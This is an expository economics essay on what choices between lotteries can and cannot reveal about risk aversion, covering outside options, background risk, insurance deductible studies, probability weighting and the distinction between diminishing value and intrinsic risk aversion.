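Suppose an observer has complete data on someone's choices between lotteries over sums up to 100, and the person always picks the higher mean. Could her true utility function be the square root? It could if her fallback's utility is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, because then

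E[max(v, K)] = v × v/10 + (100 − v²)/20 = 5 + x/20,

which is linear in x. The same approach works for any positive level of constant relative risk aversion R, as long as all the sums are above zero. The probability that the fallback is worth at most x then has to be (x/100)^R. So R could be 0, 1/2 or 50, and all the observer learns is that the person isn't truly risk-seeking. Even complete data give only a lower limit on true risk aversion.

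An observer who doesn't know that a person has a fallback can overestimate that person's willingness to take risks, but not underestimate it.

To recover v, the observer needs separate information about the fallback, such as the terms of a loan or an employment contract, because choices between lotteries reveal almost nothing about it. If G(x) is the probability that the fallback is worth at most x in money, and g is its density, then for smooth functions

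true A(x) = observed A(x) + g(x)/G(x).

For the person who seemed risk-neutral, G(x) is √x/10 and g/G is 1/(2x), which is the absolute risk aversion of the square-root function. Comparing two people's risk aversion requires less information, because if they have the same fallback in money terms, the one who acts more risk-averse is more risk-averse.

### Other risks

A background risk is uncertainty about the person's wealth that is unrelated to the choice, for example from a risky income or a portfolio of shares. Curello and colleagues prove that adding background risk, unlike adding an outside option, doesn't always reduce risk aversion.

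Background risk can increase measured risk aversion. Someone with logarithmic utility and a guaranteed wealth of 1,000 has absolute risk aversion of 0.001. If their wealth is instead equally likely to be 500 or 1,500, their absolute risk aversion for small bets is −E[u″(W)]/E[u′(W)], or 0.00167. An observer who knew only their average wealth would estimate their relative risk aversion at 1.67 rather than the true value of 1.

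But suppose u has a kink at 1,000, with a slope of 2 below it and 1 above it. A person whose wealth is certain to be 1,000 refuses an even chance of gaining 11 or losing 10, because the loss would lower their utility by 20 and the gain would raise it by only 11. If their wealth is instead uncertain and will be either 500 or 1,500, they accept the bet, because it is too small to reach the kink from either level.

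Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, show that a large enough background risk can make a bet with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10 better than refusing for everyone who prefers more money to less. Let H(a) be the probability that a person's wealth ends up at or below a if they refuse the bet. If they accept, the probability is ½H(a − 11) + ½H(a + 10). If this is at most H(a) for every a, accepting first-order dominates refusing.

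The condition is hardest to meet for very low levels of wealth. In the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, H(a) is proportional to e^(a/λ) in the lower tail. The condition there is

½e^(−11/λ) + ½e^(10/λ) ≤ 1,

which holds when λ is at least about 110, or equivalently when the standard deviation of wealth is at least 156 dollars. The theorem extends this to any distribution whose density never grows at a proportional rate above 1/λ.

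| Even chance of | Laplace | Logistic | Normal, mean $100,000, wealth never below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$11 or −$10 | $156 | $200 | $3,318 |
| +$110 or −$100 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| +$550 or −$500 | $7,784 | $9,983 | $23,525 |

*Standard deviation of background wealth that is enough to make accepting the bet dominant.*

A person who takes such a background risk into account accepts the bet whatever the shape of u, so accepting it doesn't reveal their risk attitude. If they refuse, they either violate dominance or consider the bet in isolation, which economists call narrow framing. A single refusal is enough for this conclusion, whereas Rabin's argument depends on refusals at many levels of wealth.

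Many people do refuse such bets. Mu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Nicholas Barberis and others in which 71 percent of a bank's clients, whose median wealth was over 10 million dollars, turned down a hypothetical bet to win 550 dollars or lose 500. Mu and colleagues estimate that the value of an index fund has a standard deviation of about 1 percent a day, so a client with 1 million dollars in one faces a daily risk close to the thresholds for the Laplace and logistic distributions. The bank's clients probably framed the bet narrowly, so an observer who combined it with their total wealth would draw the wrong conclusions about u.

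The result depends on the background risk including rare, large losses. In an earlier version of the paper, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) explain that if the lower tail of the background risk is thin and wealth has no floor, a sufficiently risk-averse person with constant absolute risk aversion can still refuse the bet. With a thick enough tail, that person's expected utility is minus infinity whether they accept or not, so they aren't a counterexample to the theorem. The bet must also be independent of the background risk. Someone whose job is at risk could reasonably refuse a bet that loses when their employer does badly.

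*The effect of additional background risk on mixed risk behavior* (2024) found that people in an online experiment made more risk-averse choices after their background risk increased. This result fits the logarithmic example better than the kinked one, and it suggests that at least some people take background risk into account.

To interpret someone's choice about a small bet, an observer needs to know how large the background risk is and whether the person takes it into account. An experimenter could supply a large background lottery and offer the bet twice, once on its own and once with all the final totals from the bet and lottery combined. If people accept only the second version, they are framing the bet narrowly.

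### How much wealth people count

The same question arises when wealth is certain. Suppose someone prefers a sure 75 kroner to a coin toss between 190 and nothing. If they consider only the prizes, a power utility function fits their choice when relative risk aversion is at least 0.25. If they add the prizes to a wealth of 3 million kroner, relative risk aversion has to be at least about 14,000. An observer who includes wealth that people ignore will greatly overstate their relative risk aversion, and one who leaves out wealth that they count will understate it.

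Andersen, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Asset Integration and Attitudes to Risk*, had the records to study this directly. They gave 442 adults in Greater Copenhagen 60 choices each between lotteries and matched the answers to official data on each person's property, savings, pensions, cars and debts. Their model combines wealth w and a prize y into a single amount,

(ωw^ρ + y^ρ)^(1/ρ),

and applies a power utility function to it. If ω and ρ are both 1, people simply add the prize to their wealth. If ω is 0, they ignore their wealth.

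The estimate of ω for the whole group was 0.00000625, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Average net wealth was about 3.07 million kroner (463,000 dollars), but people chose among prizes of up to 6,750 kroner as if they had 19 kroner (less than 3 dollars) of wealth. When the researchers estimated the model separately for each person, 77 percent acted as if they had less than 10 kroner, and nobody fully combined the prizes with their wealth.

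Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that their group estimate of how much wealth people counted could be too low if richer people in the sample happened to be more risk-averse, even if everyone counted all their wealth. The individual estimates avoid that problem, but because each person's wealth was the same in all 60 choices, how much of it they counted can be inferred only from how their caution changed with the size of the prizes. That inference depends on the assumed power function.

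Another part of the experiment casts some doubt on that function. For 220 of the participants, the researchers varied the stakes within the session. Someone might choose between a sure 300 kroner and an even chance of 140 or 480, and later between a sure 2,700 and an even chance of 2,540 or 2,880. Compared with the sure sum, each gamble offers an even chance of losing 160 kroner or gaining 180. A person who ignores their wealth and has square-root utility would take the sure sum in the first choice and the gamble in the second. The researchers found no significant decline in caution as the sums rose. So there is strong evidence that people don't add these prizes to their total wealth, but it is less clear what they do instead.

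Better evidence would come from following the same people as their wealth changes, for example after an inheritance, and offering them the same lotteries again. In their 2018 survey, Barseghyan and colleagues urge researchers to pay more attention to how people turn a complicated situation into the lotteries they actually compare. Any estimate of u from field data depends on an assumption about how people do this.

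### Insurance options that buyers didn't consider

A deductible is the part of an insurance claim that the customer pays. Cohen and Einav (2007), in *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, studied 105,800 new customers of an Israeli car insurer. On the average menu, a customer could pay 55 dollars more in premium to reduce the deductible by 182 dollars. A risk-neutral customer would do this only if they expected more than 0.3 claims a year. Customers averaged 0.245 claims a year, yet 18 percent chose the low deductible.

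To separate beliefs about accidents from attitudes to risk, Cohen and Einav assumed that all customers knew their own claim rates, and used actual claims to estimate how those rates varied. Choosing a low deductible then sets a lower limit on a customer's absolute risk aversion, and choosing a high one sets an upper limit. They found that most customers were close to risk-neutral about stakes of 100 dollars, but a significant minority were much more cautious. Someone with the average level of absolute risk aversion would be indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of winning 100 dollars or losing 56.

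Cohen and Einav estimated absolute risk aversion at whatever wealth each customer had in mind. They point out that their estimates therefore reflect differences in wealth as well as in attitudes to risk.

Such estimates also usually assume that customers considered every deductible on the menu. Suppose an American household has an 8.5 percent chance of a claim. It can reduce its deductible from 1,000 dollars to 500 for 41 dollars, and from 500 to 250 for another 54. If it compares all three and picks 250, its absolute risk aversion, assumed constant, must be at least about 0.0029. If it never considered 500, the choice shows only that it preferred 250 to 1,000, and the lower limit falls to about 0.0007. The estimate can also be too low, since a very risk-averse household might pick 500 because nobody offered it 250.

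The prices and probability in this example are the medians from *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021), a study of 111,890 households buying collision cover from an American insurer. The deductibles were 100, 200, 250, 500 and 1,000 dollars. The researchers assumed only that each household considered at least three of them. Which ones it considered could depend in any way on its attitude to risk. A household can therefore have overlooked at most two deductibles it would have preferred, so its choice must be one of its three favourites.

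They kept other common assumptions, including constant absolute risk aversion and beliefs that match the claim probabilities estimated from the insurer's records. They also restricted the coefficient of absolute risk aversion to between 0 and 0.03, which excludes risk-seeking.

| Assumption about the deductibles considered | Mean absolute risk aversion | Extra payment to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000 |
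|---|---|---|
| Any three or more | 0.00105 to 0.00347 | $62 to $307 |
| At least three, each deductible entering independently with its own probability | 0.00260 to 0.00264 | $211 to $216 |
| The whole menu (Cohen and Einav, Israeli data) | 0.00310 | $267 |

*The payments are in addition to the average loss of $100. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. Cohen and Einav's figure is from their version with constant absolute risk aversion.*

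The American households' choices can be explained with much less risk aversion than Cohen and Einav found. The lowest mean that fits the data is about a third of their estimate, and at least a quarter of the households could be practically risk-neutral. Cohen and Einav's figure isn't necessarily too high, since it lies inside the interval and comes from different customers in a different country. The second row shows that a specific assumption about how households come to consider each deductible can produce a very precise estimate from the same choices.

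There is good evidence that many of these households didn't consider the whole menu. Reducing the deductible from 250 dollars to 200 cost the same as reducing it from 200 to 100. If the first 50 dollars of cover was worth the price, the next 100 should have been worth it too. For practically every household, either 100 or 250 was therefore a better choice than 200 at any level of risk aversion the researchers allowed. Yet 15.2 percent chose 200, more than chose 100 and 250 combined. Standard models that add random errors to choices from the full menu can't explain this, because they predict that better options will be more popular. Taking all the choices together, the researchers estimate that at least 76 percent of households considered only part of the menu.

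Large random errors, however, weaken the lower limit on risk aversion. The limit hardly changes if the errors have a standard deviation of 10 percent of the average price difference between neighbouring deductibles, but at 50 percent the data no longer rule out that every household is risk-neutral. Both insurance studies also assume expected utility, so a household that gives too much weight to the small chance of an accident would look more risk-averse than it is.

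Barseghyan and colleagues call for direct data on which options people consider. An insurer could record the deductibles its agents quote or customers look at online. In the example, evidence that the household had compared 250 with 500 would raise the lower limit on its risk aversion from 0.0007 to 0.0029. A quote alone wouldn't be enough, since a household can receive a price for a deductible and never think about it.

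## Curved utility or weighted probabilities

Under expected utility, a 5 percent chance of an accident has a weight of 0.05. A household that gives the accident more weight than that will pay more than the expected loss for insurance, even if its utility function is linear.

### Rank-dependent utility and the dual theory

In rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, a lottery that pays a high sum with probability p and a low sum otherwise is worth

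w(p)u(high) + (1 − w(p))u(low).

The weighting function w increases from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1, and expected utility is the special case w(p) = p. Someone whose w(p) is below p gives the better outcome less weight than its probability and the worse outcome more. They can therefore prefer a lottery's average payoff to the lottery even if u is not concave. From here on, "cautious" means having w(p) below p, while "risk-averse" still means having a concave u.

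With more than two outcomes, the weight of each depends on its rank. The best outcome's weight is w evaluated at its probability. Each lower outcome's weight is the increase in w when its probability is added to the total probability of all better outcomes. Three equally likely outcomes therefore get weights of w(1/3), w(2/3) − w(1/3) and 1 − w(2/3), which add up to 1. Older theories transformed each probability separately and, as Barseghyan and colleagues explain in their 2018 survey, could therefore predict that people would choose dominated lotteries. For example, if every probability of 1/3 had a weight of 0.4, someone with a linear u would value an equal chance of 100, 99 or 98 at 118.8 and prefer it to a sure 100.

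Menahem Yaari's dual theory (1987) keeps u linear and attributes all caution to the probability weighting function w. Someone with a linear u and w(1/2) = 0.25 values a coin toss between 100 and nothing at 25, as does an expected-utility maximizer with a square-root utility function.

### Why certainty equivalents can't separate them

Suppose an observer knows the certainty equivalent C(p) of winning 100 with probability p, and nothing otherwise, for every p from 0 to 1. C rises continuously from 0 to 100. With u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, rank-dependent utility requires

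u(C(p)) = w(p).

The equation u(C(p)) = w(p) has two unknown functions, u and w. Expected utility sets w(p) = p and fits the data with the u that satisfies u(C(p)) = p. The dual theory sets u(x) = x/100 and fits the data equally well with w(p) = C(p)/100. The observer can fit the data with any continuous, increasing u that has u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, by defining w(p) as u(C(p)).

If C(p) is 100p², for instance, all of these explanations fit.

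| Utility function | Shape | Weighting function |
|---|---|---|
| √(x/100) | concave | p |
| x/100 | linear | p² |
| (x/100)² | convex | p⁴ |

Under expected utility, the same answers would determine the utility function u at every sum between 0 and 100, but they give no information about u if the probability weighting function w is unrestricted.

The people in the first two rows both value a chance p of any prize at p² times the prize, so changing the prize doesn't distinguish them. They also both choose option A six times in Holt and Laury's list. But their valuations differ when the lower payoff is substantial. The expected-utility maximizer values a coin toss between 100 and 36 at 64, and the dual-theory person values it at 52.

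### Designs that separate them

Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe's trade-off method, published in 1996, uses the same probability in every question so that its weight cancels out. For example, the questions might use a fair coin, a starting sum of 100, and two smaller sums, 4 and 16. The observer first asks for the sum x₁ that makes a toss between x₁ and 4 just as good as a toss between 100 and 16, then for the x₂ that makes a toss between x₂ and 4 just as good as one between x₁ and 16, and so on.

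Write W for w(1/2). The first two answers imply

W[u(x₁) − u(100)] = (1 − W)[u(16) − u(4)],
W[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − W)[u(16) − u(4)].

The right-hand sides are equal, so going from 100 to x₁ raises utility by as much as going from x₁ to x₂, whatever W is.

| Utility function | W | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 1/2 | 144 | 196 | 256 |
| √x | 1/4 | 256 | 484 | 784 |
| x | 1/2 | 112 | 124 | 136 |
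| x | 1/4 | 136 | 172 | 208 |

A lower W spreads the answers out, but each gap is larger than the last only if u is concave. The method would also work with an event of unknown probability, such as rain tomorrow, because the belief cancels out too. The observer only has to assume that the belief stays the same between questions.

The observer can then measure w. Scaling u so that u(100) = 0 and u(x₃) = 1 makes u(x₁) equal to 1/3. The observer finds the probability q at which the person is indifferent between a sure x₁ and a gamble that pays x₃ with probability q and 100 otherwise. At that point w(q) = 1/3, so q is 1/3 for an expected-utility maximizer and about 0.58 for someone with w(p) = p².

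As in bisection, an error in one answer carries over to the next question. If the person in the first row carelessly says 150 instead of 144 and then answers perfectly, x₂ is 203. The first two gaps become 50 and 53 instead of 44 and 52, which hides most of the curvature. People who expect to play one of the tosses for money also have a reason to exaggerate x₁, because it becomes a prize in the next question.

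Another approach holds the outcomes fixed and changes only the probabilities. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that many people find natural. They take a sure 1 million over a lottery that pays 5 million with probability 0.10, 1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing otherwise. But they prefer a 10 percent chance of 5 million to an 11 percent chance of 1 million. With u(0) = 0, rank-dependent utility turns these choices into

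[1 − w(0.99) + w(0.10)]u(1 million) > w(0.10)u(5 million) > w(0.11)u(1 million).

Dividing both ends of the inequality by u(1 million) gives 1 − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10), so the last percentage point before certainty must carry more weight than the step from 10 to 11 percent. Expected utility gives both steps a weight of 0.01, so no utility function u can explain both choices.

Budgets can separate u from w if the prices vary. Suppose two states are equally likely and a person with constant relative risk aversion R buys more of the cheaper claim, claim 1. The state in which it pays is then the better outcome, with weight W, and the first-order condition becomes

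R ln(x₁/x₂) = ln(p₂/p₁) + ln(W/(1 − W)).

In the earlier example, a person with 40 to spend at prices of 1 and 2 chose (20, 10). Under expected utility, this choice implies an R of 1, but R is 0.42 if W is 0.4 and 0 if W is 1/3. A second choice, with 40 to spend at prices of 1 and 4, can determine both R and W. If the person picks (20, 5), R is 1 and W is 1/2. If they pick about (26.7, 3.3), R is 1/2 and W is 0.41.

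Probability weights can also explain equal division without the kinks in u that expected utility needs. When one claim costs twice as much as the other, anyone with a linear or concave u and a W below 1/3 chooses equal amounts of both, whatever the budget.

### Insurance deductibles

Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, separate the two explanations in field data. They start with a household that has a 5 percent chance of a claim and pays 200 dollars for a policy with a 1,000-dollar deductible. The household will pay up to 50 dollars more to cut the deductible to 500 dollars. That fits linear utility if the household gives the claim a weight of 0.10. It also fits a weight of 0.05, the actual probability, combined with absolute risk aversion of 0.00222.

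One price can't separate weighted probabilities from curved utility, but a second price can, such as what the household will pay to cut the deductible further, from 500 to 250. With a linear u, half as much extra cover is worth half as much, so the household will pay another 25 dollars. With a concave u, the first cut was worth more per dollar of cover because it removed the worst part of the loss, so the household will pay only 18.61 for the second.

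The data cover 4,170 American households that chose deductibles for collision, other car damage and their home. Premiums varied enough between similar households for Barseghyan and colleagues to estimate the most a household would pay for a lower deductible, which they didn't observe directly. They estimated each household's chance of a claim from the insurer's records and didn't assume a shape for the probability weighting function.

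| Chance of a claim | Estimated weight | Curvature and weights | Weights alone | Curvature alone | Expected utility, fitted separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.083 | $57 | $42 | $14 | $34 |
| 5% | 0.111 | $75 | $56 | $35 | $75 |
| 10% | 0.156 | $104 | $78 | $68 | $131 |

*The last four columns give the most a household would pay to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500.*

Households with a low risk of a claim pay more for insurance than expected utility theory predicts, and households with a high risk pay less, so a single curved utility function can't match both patterns.

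Allowing for probability weights reduces the estimate of absolute risk aversion from 0.0129 to 0.00064, a twentieth of its size. If absolute risk aversion were constant at 0.0129, an expected-utility maximizer would refuse an even chance of losing 54 dollars or winning any sum, however large. At 0.00064, the same person would accept an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 107. Much of the implausible caution that Rabin identified may therefore come from using u to explain choices that depend on w.

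The smaller figure is imprecise. It fell almost to zero when the researchers halved the random error in their model, and rose to 0.002 when they assumed that every claim was for 750 dollars. The estimated weights rose in the first test and hardly changed in the second. The model also assumes that households considered every deductible on the menu, but some of the same economists later found that most car insurance customers don't. Part of the high estimated weight on accidents could come from households failing to notice the cheaper policies.

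Other theories also imply that people give accidents extra weight. One is loss aversion relative to expectations, in which an outcome hurts more if it is worse than the person expected. It replaces a probability μ with μ + Λμ(1 − μ), where Λ measures the strength of the aversion. Matching the estimated weight of 0.083 at 2 percent requires a Λ of about 3.2, but the weight at 10 percent would then be 0.39 instead of the estimated 0.156. Loss aversion could still contribute alongside a weighting function, but researchers can't use deductible choices to measure the two separately.

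A follow-up study from 2016, which Barseghyan and colleagues describe in their survey, let each household have its own u and weights. Between 70 and 80 percent of households made choices that fit a linear u with weighted probabilities, while fewer than 40 percent made choices that fit a concave u without weights. The comparison gives weights somewhat of an advantage, because even a straight-line weighting function has two adjustable numbers and the utility function had one. Still, most of these households gave no evidence of a concave u.

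Getting the explanation wrong leads to wrong predictions about other policies. The household in the earlier example would pay at most 1,000 dollars to insure fully against a 5 percent chance of losing 10,000. If it has constant absolute risk aversion and does not weight probabilities, it would pay up to about 852 dollars for a policy with a 2,500-dollar deductible, but only 750 if u is linear and the 5 percent chance gets a weight of 0.10.

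### How much weighting adds in budget experiments

Probability weights improve much on expected utility in insurance, but Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) find in *Ever Since Allais* that weights can add little to explaining how people divide budgets. They asked 168 students to divide 50 budgets among claims on three states that the students knew to be equally likely. They calculated three versions of Afriat's index for each student. The first requires only that some consistent ranking explain the choices. The second also requires the ranking to respect first-order stochastic dominance. The third requires expected utility and is calculated with the lattice method.

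| Requirement | Students with a score above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Any consistent ranking | 63% |
| A ranking that respects dominance | 28% |
| Expected utility | 16% |

Rank-dependent utility respects dominance and includes expected utility as a special case, so its score must lie between the second and the third. The second score averages 0.875 and the third averages 0.852, so weighting probabilities can improve the fit only a little. For 85 percent of the students, the gap between a perfect score and the second score is larger than the gap between the second and the third. For 65 of the 168 students, the second and third scores are equal.

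Afriat's index may exaggerate this contrast. It shrinks every budget by enough to excuse the person's worst mistake, which can hide smaller violations of expected utility. Dembo and colleagues checked for this by simulating people who respect dominance about as well as the students but otherwise choose at random. Among those with second scores above 0.95, the first shortfall was the larger one for 66 percent of students but only 4 percent of simulated people. So respect for dominance alone doesn't explain how close these students came to expected utility. When scores were between 0.8 and 0.85, however, nearly all the simulated people showed the same pattern, so it is weak evidence about the least consistent students.

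Some students clearly do weight probabilities. One bought equal amounts of two of the three claims at many different prices, which rank-dependent utility explains and expected utility doesn't. Estimating this student's u under expected utility would make it look far too curved. A larger problem for most of the others is that no u fits well, with or without weights. They often pay more than necessary for the same lottery, so an estimated coefficient of risk aversion describes them poorly.

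The two bodies of evidence are compatible. With three equally likely states, only the weights w(1/3) and w(2/3) matter, whereas most insurance claims have probabilities below 0.16. When Dembo and colleagues reanalysed an older experiment with states of unequal probability, choices departed from expected utility about as much as they departed from the more basic requirements. Allais's own evidence, though famous, may also be less secure than it seems. In an earlier version of their paper, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2021) cite a survey of 83 experiments that found his paradox somewhat fragile.

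### Distorted belief or part of preference

A household that gives a 5 percent risk a weight of 0.11 may believe that the risk is 11 percent. If so, getting it to accept the true figure would make w(p) equal to p, and the observer could again infer u under expected utility. But the household may know that the risk is 5 percent and still give it more weight than expected utility allows. Fixing its belief then does not determine w, so the observer can infer nothing about u from C(p), even when the observer and the household agree on every probability.

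Choices about a single deductible can't show whether people misjudge the probability of an accident or weight it by rank, because an accident is always the worse of two outcomes. In *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) propose using lotteries that have more than two outcomes and in which the same event ranks differently. The event's rank-dependent weight would change with its rank, but a person's belief about its probability shouldn't depend on what the event costs.

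Suppose a driver has a 5 percent chance of a broken windscreen and a 5 percent chance of a theft, and never suffers both. If the theft has the larger deductible, it is the worst outcome, and its weight is 0.111 under the insurance estimates above. The windscreen's weight is the difference between the weights for 10 and 5 percent, which is 0.045. If the deductibles were swapped, the weights would swap too. A driver who believes that each mishap has an 11 percent chance would instead give both a weight of 0.11 either way.

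*Decision-Making under Subjective Risk* (Gumen, Ok and Savochkin, 2014) makes it harder to separate belief from preference. It models people who understand that a coin is fair but evaluate a bet on it as if they were unlucky, and it treats the distorted probabilities as their "beliefs" about the lottery. In this framework, someone who is neutral towards ambiguity doesn't distort stated odds. Calling these weights beliefs doesn't help the observer, because announcing the odds doesn't remove them.

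In *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues conclude that the choices they use to measure probability weighting reflect preferences rather than a poor grasp of probability or finance. If so, better information would leave most of the weighting in place. It could still be a mistake, though the philosopher Lara Buchak defends weighting of this kind as rational.

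A third possibility is that w is neither a belief nor an attitude to risk. In *Simplicity Equivalents*, Oprea (2022) asked people to value sure payments split into parts to resemble lotteries. The usual signs of probability weighting appeared, often as strongly as with real lotteries, and people who showed them in one task tended to show them in the other. These payments involved no risk, so neither pessimism nor a dislike of risk can explain why people misvalued them. Oprea suggests that people find lotteries complicated to evaluate. An experimenter could test this by offering each lottery alongside a sure payment split up in the same way. If a person undervalues both by the same amount, the low value they give the lottery is not evidence of a concave u, even if they know the odds.

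## Whether the curvature of utility is an attitude to risk

Suppose an observer has overcome these obstacles and knows a person's u exactly. If u is concave, the person may dislike risk, or may get less out of each additional pound.

Clara and Hugo both have the utility function √x and no money apart from what they win in a lottery. Clara benefits less from each extra pound. She isn't bothered by risk as such and ranks lotteries by how much good she expects the money to do her. Hugo benefits as much from the hundredth pound as from the first, but he dislikes not knowing what he will get. Both value a coin toss between 100 pounds and nothing at 25 pounds, and they agree about every other lottery too.

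Bell and Raiffa (1988), in *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion*, describe someone who is indifferent between a sure 1,500 dollars and a coin toss between 5,000 dollars and nothing. The toss pays 2,500 dollars on average, so this person would give up 1,000 dollars on average to avoid it. Part of the 1,000 may reflect strength of preference, in that the person feels the first 2,500 dollars is worth far more than the next 2,500. The rest may reflect nervousness about the gamble, which Bell and Raiffa call intrinsic risk aversion.

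The difference matters for welfare because economists routinely use u to measure how well off people are, as Dietrich (2026) notes in *Welfare vs. Utility*. If one person with Clara's tastes has 100 pounds and another has nothing, sharing the money equally raises the sum of their utilities from 10 to 14.1. An economist using u this way would calculate the same gain for two people with Hugo's tastes, but sharing would not raise their total welfare, because every pound is worth the same to them.

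### Utility as a summary of choices

Many decision theorists deny that there is any further fact to find about Clara and Hugo. They hold that u only summarizes choices between lotteries, and that an attitude to risk is a pattern in those choices. Clara and Hugo choose alike, so on this view they have the same u and the same attitude to risk. *What's in a u?* (Alaoui and Penta, 2025) associates this view with Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage. Friedman wanted to call u a "choice-generating function" to distinguish it from the older idea of utility as satisfaction.

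The conclusion follows from the premises, and it is enough for anyone who only wants to predict choices between lotteries. But the premises leave out other evidence, such as what Clara and Hugo say about improvements in their lives, or how much free time they would give up for money. Alaoui and Penta also point out that economists don't apply the view consistently. They usually assume that a profit-maximizing firm must be risk-neutral because every dollar of profit counts the same, which doesn't follow if u doesn't measure the value of sure sums.

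John Harsanyi had a different reason for refusing to separate the two explanations. He held that u, suitably scaled, measures how good each outcome is for the person. On this view, concave utility reflects only diminishing value, and Hugo is wrong about himself. As Dietrich explains, this requires people to be neutral towards risk in value, so that a lottery is exactly as good as a sure outcome with the same expected value.

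In *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, Sarin works out what this neutrality involves. Suppose a coin toss pays one sum on heads and another on tails, and a person compares two improvements to the heads payoff, from 0 to 50 pounds and from 50 to 100. The comparison must not depend on what tails pays. Hugo breaks this rule. If he measures each toss by its certainty equivalent, the improvements are worth 12.5 pounds each when tails pays nothing, but about 48 and 27 pounds when tails pays 100. The standard axioms of expected utility allow this, so Harsanyi's view needs an argument beyond them.

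### Measuring value without risk

Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, describe a person who is indifferent between three oranges and a coin toss between eight oranges and none. The toss yields four oranges on average, so by the usual definition this person is risk-averse. But if they also feel that going from no oranges to three is as big an improvement as going from three to eight, the falling value of each additional orange fully explains the choice.

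Dyer and Sarin represent such feelings by a value function v. Going from a to b is a bigger improvement than going from c to d exactly when v(b) − v(a) is larger than v(d) − v(c). Like u, v is unique up to its zero and unit. Both functions increase with money, so there is always an increasing function h for which

u(x) = h(v(x)).

A concave h means the person dislikes risk in value. Differentiating twice and dividing by the slope gives

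A_u(x) = A_v(x) + v′(x)A_h(v(x)),

where A_u is the usual absolute risk aversion −u″/u′, and A_v and A_h are the same measure for v and h. Dyer and Sarin call the attitude in h "relative risk aversion" because it is relative to v. It is a different quantity from −xu″/u′, so Bell and Raiffa's word "intrinsic" is less confusing.

All the people in this table have the utility function √x and value the toss between 100 and nothing at 25.

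| Value function v | Value of each further pound | h(v) | Attitude to risk in value | Midpoint in value between 0 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x^0.25 | falls fast | v² | likes it | 6.25 |
| √x (Clara) | falls | v | neutral | 25 |
| x^0.75 | falls slowly | v^(2/3) | dislikes it | 39.7 |
| x (Hugo) | constant | √v | dislikes it | 50 |
| x² | rises | v^(1/4) | dislikes it strongly | 70.7 |

The last column gives the midpoint in value between 0 and 100, which is the sum that improves on nothing by as much as 100 improves on it. If the midpoint is above the certainty equivalent, the person dislikes risk in value. In Bell and Raiffa's example, if the midpoint between 0 and 5,000 dollars is 1,800, diminishing value accounts for 700 dollars of the 1,000-dollar risk premium, and intrinsic risk aversion accounts for the other 300.

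To fill in that column, an observer needs to know how people compare improvements, and Dyer and Sarin find a problem with each way of asking. Using lottery questions assumes the answer, because they recover v only if h is linear. Asking what people would pay for each improvement introduces a second good, so it works only if the strength of their preferences about one good doesn't depend on how much they have of the other. The remaining method is to ask people directly how the improvements compare, but no choice can confirm their answers.

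People do answer such questions. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* reports a field study that assessed u and v for 253 farmers in two consecutive years and found that risk attitude and strength of preference were distinct. This is some evidence against Harsanyi. But two methods of measuring the same thing can also produce different curves if people make different errors with each, as happened with choices and valuations.

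Bell and Raiffa argued that a rational person's intrinsic risk aversion A_h should be constant. In Dietrich's version of the condition, if an even chance of a value of 1 or 2 is as good as a sure 1.4, then an even chance of 2 or 3 is as good as a sure 2.4. Hugo violates this condition because the absolute risk aversion of √v falls as v rises. Clara, who is neutral, satisfies it.

Dietrich then adds the assumption that some outcomes are arbitrarily good and others arbitrarily bad. If the outcomes are all positive sums of money, this rules out Clara too, since her v never falls below zero. The only value function left for someone with u = √x is the logarithm, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Since √x equals e^(½ ln x), h is convex, so anyone who chooses like Clara and Hugo likes risk in value. More generally, people with constant relative risk aversion R all have logarithmic value functions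 in this framework. They like risk in value if R is below 1 and dislike it if R is above 1. Choices between lotteries now reveal the intrinsic attitude, but only because Dietrich assumes that outcomes become arbitrarily bad as money approaches zero.

### Adding a second good

Alaoui and Penta look for the missing evidence in choices about another good, which serves as a yardstick for the value of money. When nothing is uncertain, the person must rank combinations of money x and the yardstick y by f(x) + y, where f(x) is the value of the money in units of the yardstick. The amount of the yardstick they have must also make no difference to their choices between lotteries over money. If they maximize expected utility, their utility function then has the form

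u(x, y) = g(f(x) + y),

and g has to be linear or exponential. Having more of the yardstick adds the same amount to f(x) in every outcome, and only linear and exponential functions leave all choices between lotteries unchanged when that happens. So constant intrinsic risk aversion, which Bell and Raiffa defended as rational, follows here from what the yardstick has to be.

Hugo needs a different utility function to fit this framework. Suppose he and Clara both have constant absolute risk aversion of 0.01 over money, and the yardstick is hours of free time. Clara has a concave f and a linear g, and Hugo has a linear f and a concave g.

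| | Clara | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent of a toss between 100 pounds and nothing | 38 pounds | 38 pounds |
| Free time as good as the first 50 pounds | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Free time as good as the next 50 pounds | 6.1 hours | 10 hours |
| Certainty equivalent of a toss between 20 free hours and none | 10 hours | 7.6 hours |

An observer who sees only lotteries over money can't distinguish them, but their choices about free time differ even when no risk is involved.

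These choices show that Clara and Hugo have different preferences, but they show that Hugo dislikes risk as such only if each further hour is worth as much to him as the last. If hours lose value for him, his constant exchange rate means that pounds do too. He could then be neutral towards risk in value and still give every number in his column. Alaoui and Penta can test whether one ordinary good behaves like a yardstick for another. They also prove that if any available good is a true yardstick, so is every good that passes their tests. That any good is a true yardstick remains an assumption. Alaoui and Penta suggest constructing one from the share of a large group of anonymous strangers who each receive a token.

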